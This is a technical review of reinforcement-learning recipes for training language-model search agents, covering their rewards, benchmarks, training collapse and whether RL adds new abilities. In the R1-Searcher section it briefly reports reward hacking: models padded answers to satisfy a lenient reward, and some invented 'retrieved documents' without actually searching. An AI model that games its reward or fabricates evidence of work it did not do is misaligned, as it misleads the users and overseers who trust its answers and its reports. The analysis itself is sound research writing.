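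The update makes every token the model wrote in the correct rollout more likely and every token it wrote in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability by more than about 20% from its value when the rollout was sampled. If two of the five rollouts had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only +1.22, so a correct rollout has more influence when fewer of the others are correct.

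All the tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so a useful query and a pointless one in the same correct rollout are reinforced equally. The method relies on useful queries appearing more often in correct rollouts than in incorrect ones over thousands of questions.

When all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happens often with hard questions. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, 77% of its groups of five will contain no correct answer.

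This reward does not penalize searching. A correct rollout with three searches has the same advantage as a correct one with a single search, so only the limits on actions and length restrict how much the model searches. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search about McComb as the model verifying its answer. That may be right, but the reward also gave the model no reason to avoid a useless search.

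### Leaving retrieved text out of the update

A rollout contains both text the model wrote and passages the search engine returned. Jin and colleagues give each token a weight of 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it came from the search engine, and they calculate both the reward-driven update and the KL penalty only over tokens with weight 1. If the update included the retrieved passages, a correct answer about Curious would also train the model to recite the page on Britney Spears, and a wrong answer would train it not to, neither of which would make it better at searching. The passages remain in the context, so they still affect what the model writes next.

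Without this mask, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 43.1% to 34.3%, with losses on all seven test sets. A 3-billion-parameter model fell from 30.3% to 26.2%, though it did slightly better without the mask on two of the seven. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found a much smaller difference, 36.1% with the mask and 34.5% without it. The mask is now common practice, but the size of its benefit depends on the set-up.

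### Results on seven datasets

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models for 500 steps on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For each query, a dense retriever returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They then tested the models on those two datasets and five others. The table shows exact-match scores for the 7-billion-parameter model. Questions in the last four datasets require combining several facts.

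| Dataset | Single retrieval | Reinforcement learning without search | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9% | 29.7% | 48.0% |
| TriviaQA | 58.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| PopQA | 39.2% | 20.2% | 45.7% |
| HotpotQA | 29.9% | 24.2% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.5% | 27.3% | 38.2% |
| MuSiQue | 5.8% | 8.3% | 19.6% |
| Bamboogle | 20.8% | 29.6% | 43.2% |
| Average | 30.4% | 27.6% | 43.1% |

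The model trained without search is a good control because it learned from the same questions. Search added 15.5 points on average, and 25.5 on PopQA. The comparison with single retrieval is less controlled, because that baseline had no training on these datasets, whereas Search-R1 had also learned to give the short answers that exact-match scoring requires. The baselines don't include a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer after one retrieval, which would have shown how much the repeated searching contributes.

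Prompting alone did not make the same model good at repeated searching. It averaged 23.9% with IRCoT's prompts and 20.6% with Search-o1's, both below single retrieval. A small model seems to need training before several searches help it more than a single search does. Reinforcement learning with search also beat reinforcement learning without it at 14 billion parameters, where Search-R1 averaged 47.9% and the version without search averaged 35.7%.

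During the first 100 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model mostly learned to cut filler words. After that it searched more often, and its reward rose much faster. This pattern is consistent with the model learning to search, but part of the gain could have come from better use of its stored knowledge. Later studies examined this possibility by retraining models with broken retrievers and by counting successes over many attempts.

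The headline score also depends on details that have little to do with searching. It comes from using PPO to train a base model, one without instruction tuning. GRPO on the same model scored 35.0%, because its reward collapsed after many steps and the researchers had to go back to an earlier version of the model. On the instruction-tuned model, GRPO did slightly better than PPO, at 39.6% against 38.5%. Retrieving five passages per query instead of three lowered the average to 40.0%, and retrieving one lowered it to 37.5%. Such choices could easily account for a difference of a few points between two training recipes. The results also date from 2025 and come from small models searching an old copy of Wikipedia that suits the test questions well.

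### Partial credit, and a reward for searching at all

Some models won't start searching on their own. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that a Llama model trained only on the answer stopped using retrieval and answered directly. GRPO-style comparisons can't correct this if no rollout contains a search, because there is then no search rollout to compare with the direct answers.

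Song and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. The first stage used only 350 questions and gave a rollout 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for correct formatting, whether or not its answer was right. In the second, they dropped the search reward, scored the answer, and deducted 2 for bad formatting. Search-R1's Qwen models learned to search without such a first stage, so the need for one seems to depend on the starting model.

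Their answer score was F1, which gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the model's answer + words in the reference).

If the reference is "London, England", the answer "London" gets an F1 score of 2 × 1/(1 + 2) = 0.67, but zero under exact match. F1 doesn't help with synonyms, so "American" still scores zero against "United States".

Song and colleagues compared three answer rewards on the same Qwen model. Averaged over three datasets, the final answer contained the reference answer 60.6% of the time with an F1 reward, 59.5% with a reward for containing the reference, and 39.7% with an exact-match reward. Most of the shortfall came from two datasets. On the third, HotpotQA, exact match was just 3.4 points behind F1. Since Search-R1 did well with an exact-match reward, the low average may reflect one unlucky training run more than a general flaw in the reward.

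The models also learned to score well without doing the task properly. When the reward required only that the answer contain the reference, they wrote long answers padded with extra information. Some made up "retrieved documents" without sending a query, which is one reason for the large formatting penalty. Sun and colleagues also report padded answers under an exact-match reward, which is puzzling because a strict exact match gives a padded answer no credit.

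Training by imitation worked less well. Song and colleagues collected 4,768 successful solutions, most of which included searches, and trained the same base model to reproduce them. It averaged 50.1%, compared with 60.6% for reinforcement learning. One test question was when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The model trained by imitation wrongly identified the king from memory as George III, searched for the date of his death and gave that as the answer. The model trained by reinforcement learning first searched for the last king, found William IV and then looked up when he died.

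ReSearch shows that a model can learn to search on one set of questions and apply the skill to others. Chen and colleagues trained only on MuSiQue, using GRPO, an F1 reward and a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. Their 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model got 43.5% of HotpotQA questions exactly right, about the same as Search-R1, which had trained on HotpotQA. It also reached 47.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 25.8% for single retrieval. However, all of these are short factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia.

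### Training without a real search engine

Training a model to search takes many queries. Sun and colleagues estimated that the searches for one 12-hour run, about 64,000 of them, would cost $586.70 on Google. They replaced Google with a second language model that writes five short documents for each query. Renting the hardware for the largest model they used in this role, which has 14 billion parameters, cost $70.80.

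The simulator doesn't need to have learned the facts, because its prompt includes the question and the correct answer. Changing one word in the prompt switches its output between useful and noisy documents, and the share of noisy ones rises during training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the chance of a noisy result starts at zero, reaches 25% halfway through and ends at 75%.

At test time, every model used Google. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with the simulator averaged 40.9%, and the one trained with real searches averaged 39.5%. The difference is too small to show that the simulator is better, but the scores do show that a model can learn to query, read and answer by training on invented documents. It is less clear that the model learns to write good queries this way, because a simulator that has the answer in its prompt can return it in response to a poor query, while a real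 engine might return nothing useful.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, removed the second model as well. During training, the model writes a query, then writes the "search results" itself using only its memory, and earns a reward for a correct final answer. They report that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 35.2% on six datasets without external search in training or testing. The best ZeroSearch model averaged 34.0% and the best Search-R1 model 32.6%, both with access to Google.

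That lead comes entirely from Bamboogle, the smallest dataset, where SSRL scored 38.4% and ZeroSearch scored 15.3%. On the other five datasets, ZeroSearch leads by 37.8% to 34.6%. The two Bamboogle scores also don't seem to cover the same questions, because any score on the full set of 125 would be a multiple of 0.8%, and 15.3% is not. SSRL's lead is therefore weak evidence that a model can do without search.

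Fan and colleagues then replaced the search results their trained models had written themselves with real ones. With up to three real searches, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters improved from 30.2% to 47.9%, and the small Llama model improved from 35.2% to 41.9%. Neither had been trained with real results. They had learned the search procedure from their own memory, and the search engine supplied facts that their memory lacked. However, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 43.1% to 35.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that real results differed too much from the text this model had learned to write.

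### Rewards for single steps and charges for searches

An outcome reward is the same for a rollout that found the decisive document but misread it as for one that found nothing. Training can reward the search itself when someone has labelled the relevant documents. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) does this on BrowseComp-Plus, training a small model to manage a separate search agent's context and rewarding the model when the agent's next search returns a gold document or another key document. The open web has no such labels, which limits where this method works.

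*WebSeer* (He, Yang et al., 2025) lets the model submit several answers during training. After each submission, the program returns the F1 score as text, and the model can continue searching if the score is low. Each submission reduces the final reward, which discourages blind guessing, and very long rollouts lose up to one more point. At test time the model gets one submission and no score. WebSeer's 14-billion-parameter model averaged 82.6% on four datasets similar to its training data and 57.7% on three others, as judged by another language model. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size, with tools and web access but no search training, reached 77.2% and 51.6%, so good tools account for much of WebSeer's advantage over earlier systems.

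Penalizing searches can backfire with GRPO. Suppose each search reduces the score by 0.05 and all five attempts at a hard question fail. Four of them searched twice, so they score −0.1, and one guessed without searching, so it scores 0. The mean is −0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.04. The guess therefore gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5, as if the guess had been the only correct answer. On questions like this, the model learns to guess without searching. One solution is to apply the penalty only to correct answers. He and colleagues' discount for repeated submissions works roughly like this, because it multiplies the answer's score, and a completely wrong answer scores zero however many submissions came before it.

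*R1-Searcher++* (2025) shows that a model can search less without losing accuracy. The model first trains on supervised examples, then through reinforcement learning with a group reward and a mechanism for memorising retrieved knowledge. Across four datasets, it averaged 1.6 searches per question and a score of 55.2, compared with 2.3 searches and 52.9 for R1-Searcher, and 3.4 searches and 48.6 for Search-R1. Without the reinforcement stage, the model searched only about once per question and scored much worse, which suggests that some of the extra searching produced by reinforcement learning is useful.

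A system can also use fewer searches after training. Fan and colleagues always sent a model's first query to the real search engine. For later queries, they used the search engine only when the model's uncertainty rose while it was writing the query. Otherwise, the model wrote the results itself. This cut searches by 20% to 42%. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points for three models but fell from 46.8% to 43.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had gained most from real search.

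### Synthetic questions and the live web

The early recipes help little on much harder questions. *CAFE* (2026) tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on BrowseComp-Plus. The model scored 4.4% before training, 5.3% after supervised training on examples, and 6.8% after further training with GRPO. Newer agents start from stronger models, train on harder questions, and take far more steps.

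*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes one such recipe in detail. The model, from Alibaba, has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. Training begins with a stage its developers call agentic mid-training, in which the model continues to predict the next token, as in ordinary pretraining, but mostly on synthetic records of planning, tool use and decisions. The model then learns to imitate selected solutions from other open models before reinforcement learning begins. The final model is a weighted average of several trained versions.

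Reinforcement learning usually needs more hard research questions than people write, so developers generate them with a program. The program collects linked facts from the web into a graph and turns part of the graph into a question. It makes the question harder by making details less specific, for instance by merging entities with similar attributes. Because the program builds the question from known facts, it also has the correct answer to check the model's answer against.

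Live search engines are slow, expensive and sometimes fail. A failed request can give a good rollout a low reward, and the update would then penalize sensible searches. The Tongyi team first tested its methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia from 2024. For the final training on the real web, it placed a layer between the model and its tools to store earlier results, retry failed requests and switch to a backup service if necessary.

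The reward is still 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. To avoid groups with equal rewards, the team removes questions that the model always or never answers correctly, and adds harder ones as the model improves. The team's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also excludes some failed rollouts, such as those that reach the length limit without an answer, because training on all failures eventually made the model collapse.

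The team concluded that good data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of algorithm. That is probably true once the algorithm is stable, but in Search-R1, switching from PPO to GRPO changed one model's score by 8 points. Ignoring the failures is also a fix to the algorithm.

Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4% on BrowseComp with up to 128 tool calls per question, compared with 49.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 30.0% for the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. These systems use different base models, data and tools, so we can't tell from these scores how much reinforcement learning contributed.

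Other developers have adopted mid-training. *REDSearcher* (2026) splits it into two phases. The first teaches separate skills such as planning, and the second teaches whole interactions with many turns. It relies on synthetic data because human annotation and real web use would cost too much at that scale.

### Rollouts longer than the context

A hundred searches return more text than a model can keep in its context. Tongyi DeepResearch has a mode that limits the context to the question, a report that the model updates after every step, and the latest action and its result. Many later agents instead let the context fill up, then replace it with a summary and continue.

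Summaries make it harder to assign credit. A correct answer after three summaries and 80 searches is weak evidence that the first summary was good. Splitting a rollout at each summary also distorts the update if each segment counts as a separate example. If one of eight rollouts is split into five segments and the other seven stay whole, that rollout makes up 5 of the 12 examples, or 42% of the total instead of 12.5%.

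Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) report in *Traverse* that training on every segment was unstable and kept their agent from learning when to use its memory tool, so they train only on the last segment of each rollout. This restores equal weights and focuses training on the steps closest to the answer. However, the summaries are in earlier segments, so the reward does not directly train the agent to write them. It learns to do so mainly by imitating a stronger model beforehand.

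Traverse combines most of the ideas that appeared after Search-R1. Its questions come from knowledge graphs, and its reward includes penalties for tool use, length and tokens. The agent first lists the conditions a correct answer must satisfy, then searches, then checks its answer against the list and resumes searching if the answer fails. It can take up to 512 turns. A model with 35 billion parameters scored 72.83% on BrowseComp, far above Tongyi DeepResearch a year earlier. But Traverse started from a newer base model, and on BrowseComp it could also discard its whole context and start again when space ran out, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training recipe alone.

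*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) trains the summaries directly. After each summary, it compares the token probabilities the model produces from the summary with those it would produce from the full history. The larger the difference, the lower the summary's reward. For example, if a summary omits that a lead has already failed, the agent may search for it again, which would be unlikely with the full history. The same comparison also trains the actions that follow. On BrowseComp-Plus, with a 4-billion-parameter model, this training raised the score by 4.6 points over reinforcement learning from the outcome alone, and the agent made fewer tool calls. The gain amounts to about seven more correct answers on the 150-question test.

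The two groups disagree about what a summary should do. Jiang and colleagues want an agent working from a summary to behave as if it still had its full history. Ma and colleagues introduced resets partly because that history contains misleading evidence that keeps an agent on the wrong track. A summary that perfectly preserved the agent's behaviour would keep it on the wrong track too.

Supervised training can also produce a capable agent that works with a limited context. *ClueFlow* (2026) trains a model on examples in which it keeps a lasting record of its research and only a small window of recent text. The model scored 48.31% on BrowseComp-Plus. Managing the context also substantially improved a model trained on full histories, but that model still scored lower. The two models learned from different questions and demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training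 with a limited context.

### What leading laboratories disclose

Developers of leading open models outline their methods but withhold much of what others would need to reproduce them. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the technical reports for Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2 all describe synthetic data as the core of reinforcement learning for agents, but none comes with the data or a detailed account of how the developers made it. *MidTool* (2026) reports that the team behind the GLM models describes mid-training on reasoning and agent data with long contexts, and it offers its own open collection of mid-training data for tool use.

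Less is public about commercial research agents. The Tongyi team describes most of them as closed systems whose intermediate research steps outsiders cannot inspect, and it could compare its model with OpenAI's and Google's only by benchmark scores. Most of the detailed public recipes come from universities and from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. They show that reinforcement learning can train a search agent, but not how much similar training contributes to the performance of OpenAI's or Google's agents.

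## Tests of what a model learns from search training

A higher score after search training doesn't show what the model has learned. It may have learned to judge when a question needs a search, or it may search every time. It may now answer questions it couldn't answer before, or it may only be more reliable on questions it could already answer occasionally. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have changed the search engine, counted searches, and given models many attempts at each question.

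### Training with a broken search engine

A model that can judge whether searching helps should stop searching when the engine is useless. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four search engines. One returned random Wikipedia passages, one was BM25, and two were versions of a dense retriever.

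When trained with random passages, the model soon stopped searching. It searched more and more when trained with BM25, which often missed the relevant passage, and settled on a moderate number of searches with the dense retrievers. Average accuracy was 24.1% with random passages, 35.2% with BM25 and 43.0% with the better dense retriever. The model that stopped searching was in effect answering from memory, and its 24.1% is close to the 27.6% that Search-R1's control model reached without search. Most of the gain from search training therefore depends on the documents rather than on better recall of what the model already knows.

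The reward is enough to explain why a model gives up on a useless search engine, without assuming that the model has learned good judgement. Random passages mislead the model, so rollouts with searches are wrong more often and the update makes searching less likely. An engine that returns nothing is just as useless but doesn't mislead the model, so rollouts with and without searches score about the same and training does little to discourage searching. Small models stop searching within about 150 training steps when the engine returns random text, but they usually keep searching when it returns nothing, and some go from about one search per question to three. A model that understood when a search was worthwhile would stop in both cases.

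The models' search skills carry over to other engines. Jin and colleagues tested the model trained with the better dense retriever on a sample of SimpleQA questions. It answered 26.5% correctly with that retriever and 60.3% with Google, without further training.

Earlier training in long reasoning did not help. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's long chains reached 34.4% after search training with PPO, compared with 43.4% for the general-purpose model. With GRPO, the scores were 10.0% and 42.0%. The long-reasoning model rarely searched at the start, so training had few successful searches to reinforce. It was also built from a mathematics model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of long reasoning.

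### Whether search counts fit the question

Questions that combine several facts should take more searches than questions about one fact. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted searches for several trained models. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model averaged 1.20 searches per question on three sets of mostly single-fact questions and 1.29 on four sets of multi-step questions. A model trained with StepSearch, a method that teaches planning step by step, averaged 1.21 on the mostly single-fact sets and 2.05 on the multi-step sets.

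But results vary a lot between training runs. The 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model in the same comparison adapted more than the larger one, with averages of 1.22 and 1.65 searches. In other runs of the recipe, the larger models made 0.6 to 0.9 more searches on multi-step questions, while most of the small ones made no more. Training on multi-step questions raised the number of searches by about 0.2 on every test set, including the single-fact ones. This looks more like a general increase in searching than an adjustment to each question.

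Tang and colleagues also followed a model during training with an outcome reward. By step 50, almost every rollout included a search. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so it was looking up more and more answers that it could have recalled. Late in training, about half of the searches came after the model had found enough evidence.

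Models can learn to adapt how often they search if the reward depends on it. Tang and colleagues penalised searches in correct rollouts when the model's other attempts showed that it could answer correctly with fewer or none. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.97 searches and 48.7% accuracy, compared with 1.25 searches and 42.9% for Search-R1. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) trained a model with extra supervision on how reliable its conclusions were, which then searched more often as its uncertainty rose.

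### Needless and missing searches

Bad decisions at individual steps can go unnoticed in averages. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took each query that a model had sent and asked the same model to answer it from memory and the preceding text. Search-R1 correctly answered 27.7% of its queries this way, and R1-Searcher 20.2%. In the steps where the models had not searched, Search-R1 made errors in 34% and R1-Searcher in 63%.

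The 27.7% figure overstates the waste. Search-R1 would have failed on the other 72.3% of its queries without searching, so searching every time is sensible unless it can tell which queries it could answer on its own. The error rates also measure missing searches imperfectly, because the model can get a step wrong by misreading a passage it already has.

Wu and colleagues then changed the reward for a 3-billion-parameter model so that a correct answer earned credit only if the model had given every token of its search queries a probability above 0.4. The rate of needless searches barely changed, from 21.1% to 19.9%, but the error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. Average accuracy rose from 30.9% to 34.4%.

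### How training collapses

In many training runs, the reward rises for a while and then crashes. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found that training starts to go wrong well before the crash. They tracked the probability a model assigned to its correct rollouts during GRPO training. Between about steps 60 and 120, this probability fell while the reward was still rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the updates became very large, and training failed.

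They trace this to how GRPO assigns credit. Suppose five rollouts all begin with the query "Who directed the film Levity?" and only one ends in the right answer. GRPO normally gives the right rollout an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5, so the advantages applied to the shared query sum to zero. But text to which the model assigns low probability produces larger updates. If the wrong rollouts are improbable, the negative updates can outweigh the positive one, and the model becomes less likely to send a good query.

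This situation becomes more common as the model improves. By step 140, about 60% of wrong rollouts began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct rollout. Each fall in probability also makes later rollouts less probable, which strengthens the effect. When Deng and colleagues applied a single update to a model at this stage, the probability of correct rollouts fell for more than half the questions they checked.

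The model starts to produce nonsense before the reward collapses completely. It can still answer correctly by copying a name from a retrieved page, recalling a famous fact, or choosing correctly between two options. Some rollouts earn full reward even though their reasoning has turned into fragments of several languages and program code. The update then reinforces the nonsense along with the answer, and a researcher who watches only the reward will notice the problem too late.

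Collapse is avoidable, at least in runs of this length. Deng and colleagues added a penalty for responses becoming less probable, which improved a 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 37.1% relative to plain GRPO. Jin and colleagues gave extra reward for correct formatting, and GRPO's score on their 7-billion-parameter base model rose from 35.0% to 42.0%. PPO is usually more stable, though long PPO runs can collapse too.

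### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new began with mathematics. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving both versions many attempts at each problem. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after.

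Both results can be true. Suppose the original model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set. Its single-attempt accuracy is 2%, but it solves over 99% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training raises the chance to 50% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, single-attempt accuracy rises to 25% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Lucky guesses could also inflate the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for 25 school mathematics problems that an original model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. Their tests on code and questions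 about images gave similar results. They did not test search agents, and they suggest that interaction with an environment might lead to different results.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the clearest counterexample. A 4-billion-parameter model never solved a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts, but after reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles. This shows that large gains from near zero are possible, although the puzzles are narrow and closely resemble one another.

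*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the model a little help from a teacher on problems where every attempt fails. Once some attempts succeed, reinforcement learning can build on them. This method raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning.

Two other papers try to reconcile the results. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the range of problems a model can solve can shrink in one stage of training and grow in another. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the original model can do.

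A large gain can come from a small number of changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They had the original model write the solutions, but replaced its first-choice token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised the original model's accuracy to 18.4%. Just making it begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

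With 256 attempts per problem, this combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The trained model therefore seems to solve a narrower range of problems partly because its attempts vary less, which isn't a necessary result of its higher accuracy. But the combination runs both models at every token, so it is more useful for diagnosis than as a practical system.

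### Counting attempts and searches together

A search agent can fail because it had too few attempts or too few searches per attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measure both with pass@(k,T). This is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct when each is limited to T rounds of search. With T = 0, it is ordinary closed-book pass@k.

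To estimate it, they make n attempts at a question and count the c correct ones. The estimate is

pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 2 of 64 attempts are correct, for example, a random choice of 8 has a 24% chance of including at least one of them.

The team trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same 200 HotpotQA questions. They trained one with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers, and the other to imitate one demonstration per question, built from HotpotQA's list of supporting paragraphs. Each search returned the best BM25 match from just ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant.

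They tested all three models on 100 comparison questions, 100 sequential questions and 100 mathematics problems without search. Comparison questions name both things to look up, while sequential questions are bridge questions like the *Levity* example. The table shows the share of questions solved with up to five rounds of search.

| Questions | Attempts | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement |
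|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1 | 18.6% | 39.8% | 27.8% |
| Comparison | 64 | 82% | 85% | 86% |
| Sequential | 1 | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |
| Sequential | 64 | 77% | 73% | 81% |
| Mathematics | 1 | 42.5% | 42.7% | 43.3% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 84% | 89% | 84% |

On sequential questions, where one search must build on another, reinforcement learning slightly lowered the agent's success rate with a single attempt but raised it with 64 attempts, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training gave the agent new abilities on such tasks.

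### What the counts support

That conclusion rests on very few questions. The trained model solved five sequential questions that the original never solved, and failed one that the original solved. If training made no difference, each of these six questions would be equally likely to favour either model. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then occur 22% of the time, so the result could easily be chance.

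The comparison questions had the same split, with five gained and one lost, so the counts don't suggest that the benefit is specific to sequential search. Combining the two sets gives 10 gains and 2 losses, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is better evidence that training helped with search questions in general, though it was not the comparison Zhai and colleagues set out to make.

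These calculations also don't account for differences between training runs, and there was only one full run. A version of the same model saved 150 steps earlier solved 78 sequential questions, one more than the original. Another run, which was cut short, added a reward for finding new combinations of paragraphs. Its model gained four questions and lost three.

The original model may also have been able to answer the five newly solved questions very occasionally, since a model with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as a shift towards strategies the original model already had, so whether it counts as a new ability depends on how the term is defined. For a user who gets one answer, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 50% would matter more than whether the initial rate was exactly zero.

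The paper argues that repeated attempts with one search can't make up for a missing second search on sequential questions. Yet the original model solved 67 of the 100 questions at least once with a single search, and 76 with two. There were only ten paragraphs to search, so one result plus a remembered fact or a good guess was often enough.

They also prove that allowing more searches can't lower pass@(k,T). But on comparison questions, the original model's accuracy on a single attempt fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five. The proof assumes that an agent that would answer after two rounds still does so when allowed five. A real agent may instead keep searching and then fail to give an answer.

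### Using results or choosing queries

Zhai and colleagues report that the improvement came mainly from how the agent used search results, rather than from the queries it chose. They measured how predictable the text of 200 successful rollouts from the trained model was to the original model. The queries had a perplexity of 2.07, which is about the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens. The reasoning had a perplexity of 3.08, so training had changed it more.

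This is only indirect evidence. Queries are often made of names already in the context, so they are easy to predict. A small change to a query can also change the results a lot.

A second test points slightly the other way. The team took the queries and results from each model's successful attempts, removed the reasoning, and asked each model to answer from them. The original model answered 10 of 77 questions correctly from its own searches, and the trained model answered 11. Both answered 12 of 81 from the trained model's searches. Changing the searches made as much difference as changing the model, but differences of one or two answers are too small to support either explanation. The low scores are another reason for caution, because every set of results had already led to a correct answer. The new prompt left no room for written reasoning, which seems to have made the task much harder.

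On the five sequential questions that only the trained model solved, the original model usually found the page with the linking name. It then repeated its first question, sent an overly specific query, or picked the wrong name. In the *Levity* example, this would mean finding the film's page but not searching for Ed Solomon. Such a failure is both a poor use of the first result and a bad second query, so the two explanations overlap on the questions where the gain matters most.

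Deng and colleagues found that queries can improve during training too. The share of wrong rollouts whose first search matched that of a correct rollout rose from a low level to about 60%. In their set-up, the model learned to send good first queries faster than it learned to complete the task.

### Reinforcement and imitation

The evidence that the two training methods differ is stronger than the evidence that imitation made the original model worse. On sequential questions, the model trained by reinforcement solved nine that the model trained by imitation never solved, and failed to solve only one that the imitation model did. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. Compared with the original model, the imitation model gained three questions and lost seven, which would happen by chance about a third of the time.

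Imitation made the agent's searches less varied. In 64 attempts at a sequential question, the imitating model used an average of 14.7 different query sequences, compared with 40.1 for the original model and 45.5 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Less variety makes extra attempts less useful, which helps explain the imitating model's low score with 64 attempts.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's own exploration, because both models trained on the same 200 questions. But reinforcement learning also involved much more training. It used 16,000 rollouts and took about 55 hours, while imitation made three passes through 200 demonstrations in about 12 minutes. The demonstrations also followed a fixed template. This kind of imitation narrowed the agent's search in the experiment, but imitation with a larger and more varied set of demonstrations might not.

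On comparison questions, imitation was clearly better for a single attempt, at 39.8% against 27.8%. Part of that gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. Without any searches, the original model got only 1.5% right, far less than guessing between two options should give, while the model trained by imitation got 26.7%.

Larger systems use both imitation and reinforcement learning, and imitation can account for most of the improvement. In WebSeer, He and colleagues first trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate long solutions that included wrong answers and their corrections. This raised its accuracy on HotpotQA from 62.9% to 68.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 70.9%. The same imitation training lowered the HotpotQA scores of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, although they used their tools much more. Reinforcement learning did little to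 improve these smaller models, which began to repeat themselves and send malformed tool calls.

Reinforcement learning after imitation can also change how an agent works. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 rollouts from a general tool-using agent before and after this stage. Afterwards, the agent used specialised tools more, checked its own work more often and recovered better from failed commands. Recovery was still its weakest skill, and the paper suggests this skill may need dedicated training data.

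### From small models to frontier agents

Most of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, questions that Wikipedia can answer, and a handful of searches per question. The most capable agents are much larger and may search the live web a hundred times for one answer. Results about how a reward works should transfer to them better than particular search counts or scores. A reward that depends only on the final answer gives an agent of any size no direct reason to avoid a harmless but useless search. But developers of commercial agents don't disclose their full rewards, so we can't infer from this how those agents behave.

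Some patterns change when agents train on longer searches. With REDSearcher, reinforcement learning reduced the average number of tool calls from 100.6 to 90.1, while the score on BrowseComp rose from 39.4% to 42.1%. In WebSeer, imitation learning raised the typical number of calls from about 3 to 10, and reinforcement learning brought it back to between 5 and 8, probably partly because very long rollouts were penalised. Both agents already searched a great deal before reinforcement learning, whereas Tang and colleagues started with a model that searched little. Outcome rewards can therefore increase or reduce searching, depending on how much the model searches at the start.

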